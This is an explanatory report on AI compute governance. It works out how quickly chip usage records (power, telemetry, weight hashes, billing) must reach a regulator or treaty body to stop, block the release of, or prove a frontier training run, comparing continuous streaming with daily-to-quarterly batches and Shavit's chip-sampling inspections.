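# How quickly AI chip usage data must reach an overseer to catch a frontier training run

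## What usage data shows and why its delay matters

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually working for weeks or months. This leaves records of the chips' power use, data traffic and billed hours. Compute monitoring is the proposal that governments use such records to check whether companies and other states follow rules on AI development. Much of it has not yet been implemented. Its usefulness would depend partly on what the records show and partly on how soon they arrive. Records that arrive after training has ended are too late to stop it, but they may still arrive in time to block the model's release or support a penalty.

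### What a frontier training run is

A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. It usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network huge amounts of text, images or other data, and software adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) a little at each step. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks and the software rewards good attempts. This stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Reinforcement learning can also be a large computation, so the length of a run has to include both stages. The developers of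 MiMo-V2.6-Pro spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning and used thousands of chips in a single run, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 of them per second at its peak, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day, and analysts often convert other chips into H100-equivalents. Real runs fall short of peak speed. At an assumed 40% of peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100 chip-days, which is roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days or 96,000 chips for 30. Within engineering limits, an operator with spare chips can therefore shorten a run, which leaves less time for anyone to notice it.

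Rules on AI often start at a FLOP threshold, and the choice of threshold also affects how quickly usage data must arrive. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models the developer Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December, and that the company now recommends that rules begin at 10^25. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The 32,000 chips in the calculation above would finish a 10^25 FLOP run in nine days.

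### What a usage record can contain

The operator is the company or state that runs the monitored chips. A usage record is a log of what a chip or cluster of chips did. Cloud companies already keep the simplest records for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, chip types, the layout of the network between chips, power draw and network traffic. An overseer can learn from these records that a customer used, for example, 30,000 chips for two months, but can't be certain what the customer did with them.

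Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log much more about each job. For research jobs, companies would record the chip-hours, chip type, time window, owner, code and datasets. For jobs that run a finished model, they would record which model it was. An overseer could identify a training run from these entries almost at once, provided they are true. Because the operator writes the entries, Dean and Larsen add an outside auditor. Ansari points out that compute rules and voluntary schemes in the European Union, the United States and Britain have also relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

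Physical measurements depend less on the operator's honesty. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second. The readings include how busy the processor and memory are, power draw, temperature, clock speeds and data traffic in and out of the chip, and none of them reveals the model or its data. Someone still has to prevent the operator from falsifying these readings. A power meter outside the operator's control avoids that problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for signs of training in the power draw of a whole facility. About once a second during training, the chips switch between a burst of calculation, which draws a lot of power, and an exchange of results, which draws less. In their simulations,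 two readings a second were enough to follow this pattern.

A third kind of record identifies the model itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that firmware on each chip interrupt it at random moments and compute a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can feasibly turn back into the data, so it identifies the weights without revealing anything about the model. An inspector who finds a hash can demand the matching weights and their training history, and a refusal counts as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same idea to network traffic. The overseer hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that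 traffic.

These methods are at very different stages. Ansari rates billing records as deployable now. A secure FLOP counter inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and then another four years to spread widely enough. No usage record covers chips that the overseer does not know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, and the timing calculations below assume that the overseer is already monitoring the chips.

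### Who receives the records

The overseer is whoever receives the usage data to check it. It could be a domestic regulator. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes one that would approve large training runs in advance, inspect them routinely over the months they last, and be able to pause a run if its model turned out far more capable than predicted. The overseer could also be a treaty body. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states would accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters. Private auditors could also fill the role. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announces a plan to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment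 teams.

The speed of the response depends partly on who the overseer is, even when the data are identical. A regulator with the power to pause a run can act on an alert itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for many AI treaty proposals, mostly cannot act alone. Baker and colleagues note that it refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, and leaves enforcement to them. An AI treaty body that worked the same way would lose time referring the case to states.

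### Three delivery schedules

With continuous streaming, chips or sensors send records as they produce them. In one version of Shavit's scheme, the chip signs each hash, sends it to a server that the overseer trusts, and cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt.

With batch upload, the operator collects records over a fixed period, such as a day or a quarter, and delivers them together. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, with totals for the computing the company used for research, customers and other purposes.

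When inspectors collect usage records in person, the records stay in place until the visit. In the other version of Shavit's scheme, each chip stores its hashes in memory that only the firmware can write to. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, either at the data centre or at a neutral site, and check for signs of tampering. They need the logs because they cannot see what a data centre did before they arrived. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore treats chips with activity logs as a likely precondition for catching unauthorised training through inspections.

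How often a device takes readings doesn't determine how often the overseer receives them. A power meter may take 20 readings a second but hold them for a year until the next visit, so the overseer would get a very detailed record up to a year late. Notices triggered by events, such as the start of a large job, follow no fixed schedule and need separate treatment.

### From reporting interval to reporting delay

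The reporting interval, *I*, is the time between deliveries of records. The reporting delay is the time from an event on the chips until the overseer has a usable record of it. This delay includes the wait for the next delivery and a processing time, *a*, for transmitting the records, decrypting them and checking that they are intact.

Suppose an event happens at time *t* after the last delivery. Its record waits *I* − *t* for the next one and then takes *a* to process, so the delay is *I* − *t* + *a*. An event just after a delivery has *t* close to zero and waits longest. If events are equally likely at any point in the interval, the average of *t* is *I*/2. This gives:

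- worst delay = *I* + *a*
- average delay = *I*/2 + *a*

With a processing time of one day, the results are:

| Reporting interval | Average delay | Worst delay |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 day and 30 seconds | 1 day and 1 minute |
| One day | 1.5 days | 2 days |
| 30 days | 16 days | 31 days |
| 365 days | 183.5 days | 366 days |

Moving from daily batches to a stream only cuts the worst delay from two days to one, because processing the data still takes nearly a day. If software cut processing to a minute, the worst delay would fall to two minutes with streaming but would barely change with annual reporting. An overseer therefore gets the full benefit of streaming only if it can also process the data quickly.

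Planning for the worst case is safer, because an operator that knows the delivery dates and wants to hide a run will start it just after one of them. Surprise visits remove that option but can make the wait longer. If visits average one per interval *I* and the chance of a visit is the same at every moment, however long ago the last one was, the average wait is *I* rather than *I*/2. The wait has no upper limit, and about one in twenty exceeds 3*I*.

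### The timing test

Two periods matter besides the reporting delay. Recognition time is how long the overseer must observe activity before it can tell training from other work with an acceptable false-alarm rate. With power readings, this may be from minutes to a day or more, depending on how hard the operator tries to hide the training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise still escaped detection 13% of the time after a full day. Enforcement time runs from the alert to an action that halts the run, blocks the release or imposes a penalty.

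These periods add up. If recognizing a training run takes five days of activity, the evidence is complete only at the end of the fifth day, and that day's activity may not be reported until a full reporting interval later. The total delay an overseer can accept depends on its goal.

**Stopping a run.** Recognition time + reporting delay + enforcement time must be shorter than the run.

**Stopping a release.** The same sum must be shorter than the training run plus the release gap, the time from the end of training to public release. First internal use needs a separate date, since a developer can use a model internally well before releasing it. Once the weights are outside the developer's control, the chance to stop a release has largely gone because, as Shavit warns, others can copy them undetectably.

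To prove a violation after a training run has ended, the usage records only have to last until someone examines them. If an operator overwrites its logs after 90 days and an inspector comes once a year, the logs of any run that ended in the first nine months of that year will be gone by the time of the inspection.

Monitoring systems are often designed for particular aims. Shavit's inspections are designed to catch a run within a set number of days after it ends (30 in the worked figures), which suits the second and third aims. To catch a run before it finishes, Shavit would sample chips on a rolling basis and look for a fraction of the forbidden amount of training.

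An overseer has good reason to act before the last day of a run, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. *Certified Safe* considers a model that matches the best in the world after a third of its training. A halt on day 99 of 100 would leave the operator with nearly everything it wanted. An overseer worried about this should replace the full length of the run in the first test with the latest point at which a halt would still be useful.

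For example, a 100-day run might have a release gap of 60 days, with 5 days for recognition, 1 for processing and 20 for enforcement. With reports every 30 days, the worst case is 5 + 30 + 1 + 20 = 56 days, which is soon enough to stop the run but six days too late to halt it by the midpoint. With reports every 90 days, the worst case is 116 days. The run has ended by then, and the operator may have been using the model internally for 16 days, but the public release is still 44 days away. With annual reports, the worst case is 391 days, which is after the release, so the data can only prove that the run took place.

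Rival states also face a limited response window, the time a state has to respond to a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading state that pauses its AI development under a treaty while a follower secretly continues. The leader's response to an alarm must take less time than the follower needs to catch up. In the model, that catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, because the world's stock of computing power keeps growing. Annual collection, with a worst delay of 366 days, would use up the whole window even at the start of the treaty. Quarterly reports would fit at the start, but their 91-day delay would take up a growing share of the window as it shrinks.

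## The case for continuous reporting

With continuous reporting, an overseer can receive evidence of a training run within minutes of the chips starting work. Supporters argue that an alert during the run leaves time to stop it before there are finished weights for anyone to copy. They also argue that a constant flow of records leaves the operator no unwatched period in which to cheat.

### Why the alert has to come during the run

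Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the operator has trained the model and copied it, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". Shavit points out that running a finished model takes much less traffic between chips than training it, so people could run copies on consumer graphics cards that no overseer monitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as further training, and that controls on use are more invasive.

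Streaming helps an overseer more when the training run is short. It delivers data about a day sooner than daily batches, which matters little in a 100-day run. But the MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and a large cluster can pass that limit in less than a day. At 40% of peak speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100 chip-days, which is 22 hours on 32,000 chips or 7 hours on 100,000. A daily batch could easily arrive after such a run had ended. Even streaming would be too slow if the overseer took a full day to recognize the run, but the draft also requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins.

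A complete log delivered at the end of the month covers every minute of that month, so the argument about unwatched periods is only partly right. But until then the operator holds the only copy, and has weeks to delete entries or invent a consistent false account. With continuous reporting, the operator must produce any false reading while the chips are working, and the overseer notices a missing reading at once. Shavit describes a similar weakness in inspections, where an operator might put off installing the required logging firmware until shortly before the visit. Requiring chips to confirm their firmware remotely at an earlier date would make this harder.

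### Who asks for continuous monitoring

"Continuous" can mean that someone observes the chips at all times, or that data flows to a distant overseer at all times. The MIRI draft requires constant observation, through methods that include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors for power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. According to the draft, chip owners could probably bypass remote monitoring with today's technology, so until the technology improves, the chips must be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. An inspector in the building can raise an alarm without sending usage records over a network. The treaty's technical body could then order a pause if an approved run showed worrying capabilities, and states would have to halt any run they found above the limits.

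The MIRI draft cites US precedents for permanent oversight of private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

Baker and colleagues are less strict about timing. Three of their six layers of verification use equipment that could report continuously: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors for quantities such as power. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. In their framework, the overseer checks compliance periodically, at a frequency it chooses, so a treaty could use all six layers without continuous reporting.

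*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for private auditors, with more continuous monitoring at higher levels. The second level includes some, alongside records of how the company allocates its computing power. At the highest level, auditors would verify continuously, with a full understanding of the company's hardware, and try to detect active deception. The aim is "treaty-grade" confirmation of the company's risks. Continuous verification is therefore a tool for cases where the overseer suspects that the operator may lie, which are also the hardest test of the equipment.

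### From chip to alert

Commercial software already does much of what continuous reporting would require. Nvidia offers data centres a free service called Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each machine reads the chips' power draw, temperature, utilisation and errors, and streams the readings to Nvidia's cloud. A sample configuration in Nvidia's documentation has the program collect readings every two minutes. The service analyses them in near real time and can email the customer about a fault. Once a day, or on demand, it also checks the chips for tampering. Each chip signs measurements of its own state, and another Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. This check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

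An overseer could not rely on this feed as it stands. Nvidia describes the service as opt-in, and customers install and manage the software themselves, so an operator could switch it off. The readings also pass through the operator's own machine, where a dishonest operator might alter them. One reading every two minutes is also too infrequent to show the roughly one-second rhythm that Kimpson, Baker and Graham look for in power data. Software built for oversight could take readings every second and send them in batches every two minutes.

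More trustworthy readings require different hardware. Ansari considers the performance counters in existing chips the weakest option against a determined cheat, because they are debugging tools that firmware can access. A stronger design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case between the AI chip and the outside world, where it monitors every instruction and data transfer. How much this would slow the chip is still unknown. Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and using the enclosed processor where the overseer needs more assurance.

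Simple readings produce a manageable amount of data. Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses nine readings per chip per second. At four bytes each, 100,000 chips would produce 3.6 megabytes a second, which an office internet connection could carry. Network taps produce far more, and Baker and colleagues calculate that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. An overseer would have to sample that data or analyse it inside the data centre, and send out only the results.

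### Chips that wait for an acknowledgement

In Shavit's streaming scheme, a chip sends the overseer's server a signed hash of its weights, then stays frozen until the server acknowledges it. The reports must come at random times, because an operator that knew the moment in advance could swap in harmless weights. The chip also copies its part of the model to storage that the operator controls. The operator then gives the overseer a hashed account of the training that produced those weights, and the two sides check it without exposing the model or its data.

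In Shavit's worked figures, each chip reports only once every ten days on average, but a large cluster would still report almost constantly. With 30,000 chips, the server would receive 3,000 hashes a day, or one every 29 seconds.

The overseer cannot tell from a hash alone whether a run is legal, so how soon it can raise an alert depends on how quickly the operator must account for the weights. If the deadline is two weeks, the overseer may wait that long for an answer about a hash that arrived within a second. A scheme meant to stop runs would need a much shorter deadline, or a rule that operators register each run before it starts.

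Continuous reporting would also need inspectors. Shavit expects signed remote reports to deter most operators, but not a well-resourced one with unlimited physical access to its own chips. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Most physical attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could later find, so Shavit combines the reports with inspections.

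Snapshots can also slow training, because the chips in a run work in step and may all have to wait when one freezes. If each of those 3,000 daily pauses held up the whole run for one second, the operator would lose 50 minutes a day, or about 3.5% of its computing time. At a tenth of a second, the loss would be five minutes. Shavit proposes taking snapshots as rarely as possible while still catching large runs. If each chip reported a tenth as often, a 30,000-chip cluster would still send a hash about every five minutes.

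A failure of the overseer's server would be more disruptive. In a one-hour failure, about 125 of the 30,000 chips would try to report, receive no acknowledgement, and freeze. A company using the chips independently to answer customers' questions would lose 0.4% of its capacity. A training run that needed all the chips would stop when the first one froze, on average after half a minute, unless its software could replace that chip. A hostile overseer could cause the same stoppage by withholding acknowledgements.

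Baker and colleagues describe a gentler scheme, offline licensing, in which chips report periodically and lose some of their functions only if no confirmation arrives within a set time. With a grace period of 24 hours, a short server failure would not interrupt any chip's work, but a chip could also work unseen for up to a day. In another version, a few of the operator's own chips issue the confirmations while the overseer monitors their communications. The overseer then knows which chips are active but cannot stop them.

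### What a rival could learn from the feed

The overseer of a live feed would also learn things it does not need to know. Daley warns that a series of usage reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages may show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite images, power data and hiring records, or store them to analyse later with better AI systems. Live reporting adds to the danger because it shows which data centres are down today, whereas an old record of an outage is mostly of historical interest.

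Daley builds on the work of political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a crisis or war. Daley thinks this problem can reinforce itself in AI. A state that fears spying restricts its data, which leaves its rival less sure of compliance. The rival then demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach because the software that detects forbidden training also helps with espionage.

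Supporters of streaming can reply that the overseer needs very little of this information. Equipment that both sides have examined could analyse the readings inside the data centre and send out only a yes-or-no verdict. One verdict an hour comes to 8,760 bits a year, or about one kilobyte. Baker and colleagues note that an operator who knows which tests the equipment runs may be able to predict the correct output and check that nothing else leaves.

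The operator could instead stream hashes of its usage records and keep the records on site. It could not then change the records without the overseer noticing. This would help prove a violation afterwards, but hashes alone would not alert the overseer in time to stop a run.

Daley calls the general requirement filterability, meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley regards success against a hostile state as conjecture. Under the MIRI draft's more traditional approach, sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The draft also cites the START I treaty, under which the United States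 and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights.

Secrecy is a much stronger objection between rival states than within one country. A domestic regulator can protect trade secrets by law, and a company has less to fear if its own government learns about an outage. Rival states would probably accept a feed of verdicts at most, and even that would require on-site equipment that both trust.

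### Outgoing links and isolated sites

Any outgoing connection gives thieves another possible way to steal a model's weights. Monitoring devices could also contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. To reduce these risks, Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides inspect, with physical limits on how much data a device can send. In many cases they would disconnect the devices from the internet entirely. This would make it hard for the devices to leak data and for the overseer to send a command to many of them at once.

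A one-way link is a possible compromise, since it lets readings out but no commands in. But it would not work with Shavit's acknowledgements, because each chip has to receive a reply before it can continue.

Some data centres have no outside connection, a precaution known as an air gap. For these, Shavit relies instead on hashes that inspectors collect, which is slower than streaming the data. Exempting such sites from fast reporting would also give a cheat an obvious place to hide a run. Alternatively, sensors could stream data within the building to resident inspectors, or to a computer that both sides guard, and only an alarm would be sent outside. The MIRI draft's on-site methods would allow this, but every isolated site would then need permanent staff or equipment that could raise the alarm itself.

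### Gaps in the feed and the staff to read it

When a feed goes silent, the overseer cannot immediately tell a broken cable from a deliberate disconnection. It will accuse honest operators if it treats every gap as a violation, but dishonest operators will exploit short gaps if it excuses them. If the rules let a feed be down for 1% of the year, an operator could use all 3.65 days in one outage. With 32,000 chips, that is enough time for a 22-hour run of 10^24 FLOP, but not a nine-day run of 10^25.

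Local storage largely solves the problem of outages, provided that the operator cannot alter it. The devices keep recording during an outage and send the missing records afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips also keep a secure count of the records they generate, so that the overseer can tell if any are missing. The sample configuration for Nvidia's agent keeps records for only 24 hours, and an overseer would want much longer. An overseer can respond to every gap that remains unexplained if it starts with a request for clarification. Baker and colleagues list this as the mildest response, followed in order of severity by a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties.

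More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose an overseer monitors 500 clusters with a detector that wrongly reports training in one check out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, hourly checks would produce 12 false alarms a day, while daily checks would produce one every two days. Software can filter out many of these before a person sees them. Baker and colleagues consider both fixed tests and AI agents for this, but are unsure when the agents will be reliable enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works at a comparable scale, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world.

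Someone still has to be on duty to act on the alarms that remain. Keeping one post filled day and night takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours. If the office closes from Friday evening to Monday morning, an alarm can go unanswered for about 60 hours, which is longer than the two-day worst-case delay for daily batches.

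## The case for daily to quarterly batches

A training run that lasts months leaves an overseer time to spare. In the earlier example of a 100-day run, the overseer needed five days to recognise training, one to process the records and 20 to enforce the rule. With a live feed, it could halt the run on day 26. Daily batches would let it do so by day 27, and fortnightly batches by day 40, still before the midpoint. The two weeks between batches give both sides time to check the records and remove the operator's secrets before anything leaves the site.

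### What the extra days are for

Someone has to interpret chip logs before they are much use. Dean and Larsen want each AI company to sort its jobs by whether they make AI more capable. Many jobs are hard to classify, so the company would use both AI classifiers and human reviewers. It would also convert usage of its different chips into a common unit and estimate how many chips sat idle. An overseer receiving a stream of raw logs would have to do this work itself or wait for the company to do it.

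Summaries also reveal less. Daley was concerned that frequent reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and when its data centres fail. A fortnightly total of chip-hours shows neither, and the operator can read the whole report before sending it.

Less frequent checks would also produce few enough false alarms for investigators to look into each one properly. In the earlier example, hourly checks on 500 clusters produced 12 false alarms a day. With the same error rate of one in 1,000, checking each cluster once per fortnightly batch would produce 13 a year.

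Some checks are too slow for a live feed. In Shavit's scheme, for example, operators must supply a hashed training history, which the overseer tests by picking sections of the training to repeat. The operator loads the real code and data onto a neutral cluster that has no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster confirms that these inputs match the hashes, repeats the chosen sections and reports only a pass or a fail. Shavit leaves open how to ensure that a faked history always fails.

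Batches give the operator days or weeks to rewrite its records. Sending the overseer a hash of each day's records every night would remove that chance. But the hash would not reveal records that were false from the start, so the overseer still needs some way to check the chips themselves.

### How many chips inspectors must check

Shavit's paper is the original formal treatment of this problem. It works out how many chips inspectors must examine to catch a forbidden run within a chosen number of days of its end. The result, Equation 1, is easier to read in two parts:

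*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)] × (*T*ₘ / *T*)

*q* = [*H* / (*a* × *T* × *C*)] × (1 − e^(−*f* × *T*ₘ))

The symbols are:

- *s*: the number of chips that inspectors examine in each monitoring period
- *T*ₘ: the length of the monitoring period in days, which is also the longest acceptable wait after the run ends
- *T*: the length of the run in days
- *H*: the size of the run in FLOP
- *a*: the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day (not the processing time, as in the earlier formulas)
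- *C*: the number of chips the operator owns
- *f*: the average number of snapshots of the model's weights that each chip logs per day
- *p*: the probability of catching the run
- *q*: the probability that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run
- e: the mathematical constant, about 2.718

A run of *H* FLOP that lasts *T* days needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. Dividing by *C* gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The chip must also have logged a snapshot, and because snapshots happen at random, the chance of at least one in a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ). Multiplying these two chances gives *q*.

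If inspectors examine *n* chips, the chance that none of them holds evidence is (1 − *q*)^*n*. That chance must be at most 1 − *p*, so *n* must be at least log(1 − *p*)/log(1 − *q*). Inspectors can spread those *n* chips over all the monitoring periods in the run, so Shavit multiplies *n* by *T*ₘ/*T* to get the number of chips to inspect in each period.

One of Shavit's worked examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP by an operator with 100,000 H100 chips. Each chip logs one snapshot every ten days on average, and the overseer wants a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. At peak speed, the run takes about 115,000 chip-days. Spread over a year, it occupies 314 chips, or 0.314% of the total. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of logging at least one snapshot in 30 days, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot of the run, *q*, is 0.298%. Inspectors therefore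 need to examine about 770 chips a year, or 63 a month.

The operator would gain little by changing the length of the run. A 30-day run would need 3,819 chips, but the number inspectors would have to examine each year would barely change, at 758. Shavit calculates that making a run up to 100 times longer, on proportionally fewer chips, lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

The example assumes that training uses every chip at peak speed, which makes the run as hard to find as possible. At 40% of peak, the same run would take 2.5 times as many chip-days and leave more snapshots, so about 310 samples a year would be enough.

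### What daily checks would cost

Suppose the overseer wants to catch the 30-day run within one day of its end. If the chips still log a snapshot every ten days, a chip has only a 9.5% chance of logging one in a given day. The overseer would then need about 7,690 samples a year under Equation 1, roughly ten times as many as with monthly checks.

Logging more often would solve this. At three snapshots per chip per day, the chance of at least one in a day is again 95%, and the requirement falls back to 758 samples. But a run on 30,000 chips would then pause 90,000 times a day. If each pause held up the whole run for a tenth of a second, the operator would lose 2.5 hours of computing time a day, or about 10%, compared with five minutes at the original logging rate.

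The tenfold increase is an upper limit, because old snapshots stay on the chips. Equation 1 includes only the snapshots from one monitoring period, so with daily checks it leaves out those from earlier days of the run. If inspectors use the older snapshots too, daily checks on the 30-day run take about 1,030 samples a year, only 1.4 times the monthly number. Travel would then be the larger burden, since inspectors would examine about three chips every day instead of 62 once a month.

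The formula does not cover monitoring periods longer than the run. For a three-day run and a 30-day period, it would count 30 days of snapshots when there were only three days of training. For this case, Shavit proves separately that a faster run on more chips is no harder to catch. The total number of snapshots stays the same, but they are spread over more chips, so inspectors are more likely to pick a chip that has one. If the operator in the example finished in three days, using about 38,000 chips, each sampled chip would have a 9.9% chance of holding evidence, compared with 3.6% for the 30-day run. The evidence might still reach the overseer up to 30 days after the model was finished.

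### Catching a run before it ends

Equation 1 also leaves a gap just above the threshold. If a rule bans training above *H* FLOP, a snapshot from the first *H* FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. Shavit's method therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach 2*H*. To make the guarantee start at *H*, an overseer can use *H*/2 in the equation, which doubles the number of samples required.

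To catch a run before it is complete, Shavit would lower the target further and sample chips on a rolling basis. Suppose a run will reach the legal limit on day 120, and the overseer sets its target at a quarter of that limit. The run passes the target on day 30 and reaches twice the target on day 60. With a 30-day monitoring period, inspectors have a 90% chance of finding evidence by day 90, a month before the operator breaks the rule. If the target were half the limit, they would not have that chance until day 150, a month after the run reached the limit.

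If the legal limit is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the lower target requires about 3,070 samples a year, four times as many as before. It would also flag some lawful runs as suspicious, since a run that has reached a quarter of the limit may be about to stop. The overseer would have to ask the operator what it planned to do next. These dates don't include the time needed to check the operator's explanation of a snapshot.

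### An inspectorate for the whole world

Several operators could each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run, which would make the run hard to find at any one of them. A government could even force its companies to do this. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single stock and sampling from it.

Shavit's estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would take roughly 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

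The number of inspectors rises in proportion to the number of chips, so a stock of 100 million chips would need about 2,320 inspectors. The estimate also assumes that every chip has the logging firmware. Shavit expects that some chips would have to be exempt at first, because they also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there is no simple way to distinguish that work from training using the firmware. The guarantee would cover only the chips that operators allowed the overseer to monitor.

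### Proposed and actual schedules

The shortest proposed interval for batches is a day. The forum post *publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety* bases its proposal on the prediction that the first company to build artificial general intelligence will secretly use as much computing power as it can, as fast as it can. Daily spending figures could expose a sudden surge, but they would show much less if the company moved chips it was already paying for from other work to the secret project.

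Dean and Larsen proposed their fortnightly reports in November 2026. In their invented example, a company uses 66% of its computing for research that improves AI capabilities. Each report would give such shares, explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used.

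Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry a penalty. The disclosures would first appear in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Later, they would move into financial reports or become a direct legal duty. The disclosures are meant to let companies prove that they are limiting capabilities research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

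The scheme is still a proposal. Dean and Larsen published it quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail. A week later, elifland and romeo (2026) published *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, which compares such a cap with making companies wait before they use new models for AI research. They judged the cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

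Anthropic has published real figures for only one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing that week and that research done by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic released the figures on 17 September, 59 days after the week ended. An overseer could not calculate the size of any training run from these percentages, but they are an early test of whether a company can produce such figures. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The outside evaluators the company plans to bring in would monitor measures like these.

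In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting. Its draft rule would have required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and computing clusters with a peak speed above that of about 100,000 H100 chips. The reports would have covered plans for the next six months as well as current activity, so an honest company would have declared many runs before they began. The draft depended on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

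Public companies already report their finances every quarter. Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The results came out 33 days after the quarter ended, so spending on 1 July became public 124 days later. The prospectus also breaks down the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year. Most went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

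Auditors check much of this financial data, but it is far too coarse to reveal a training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If an H100 costs $2 per hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed would cost about $139 million, or 1.4% of that amount.

### Short runs inside long totals

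The main objection to batches applies to computing totals as well as to money. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and trains at 40% of peak speed. The table shows the share of the company's computing capacity that one run would use if it started and finished within a single reporting interval.

| Reporting interval | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 29% | Too large to finish |
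| 14 days | 2.1% | 21% |
| 30 days | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 90 days | 0.3% | 3.2% |

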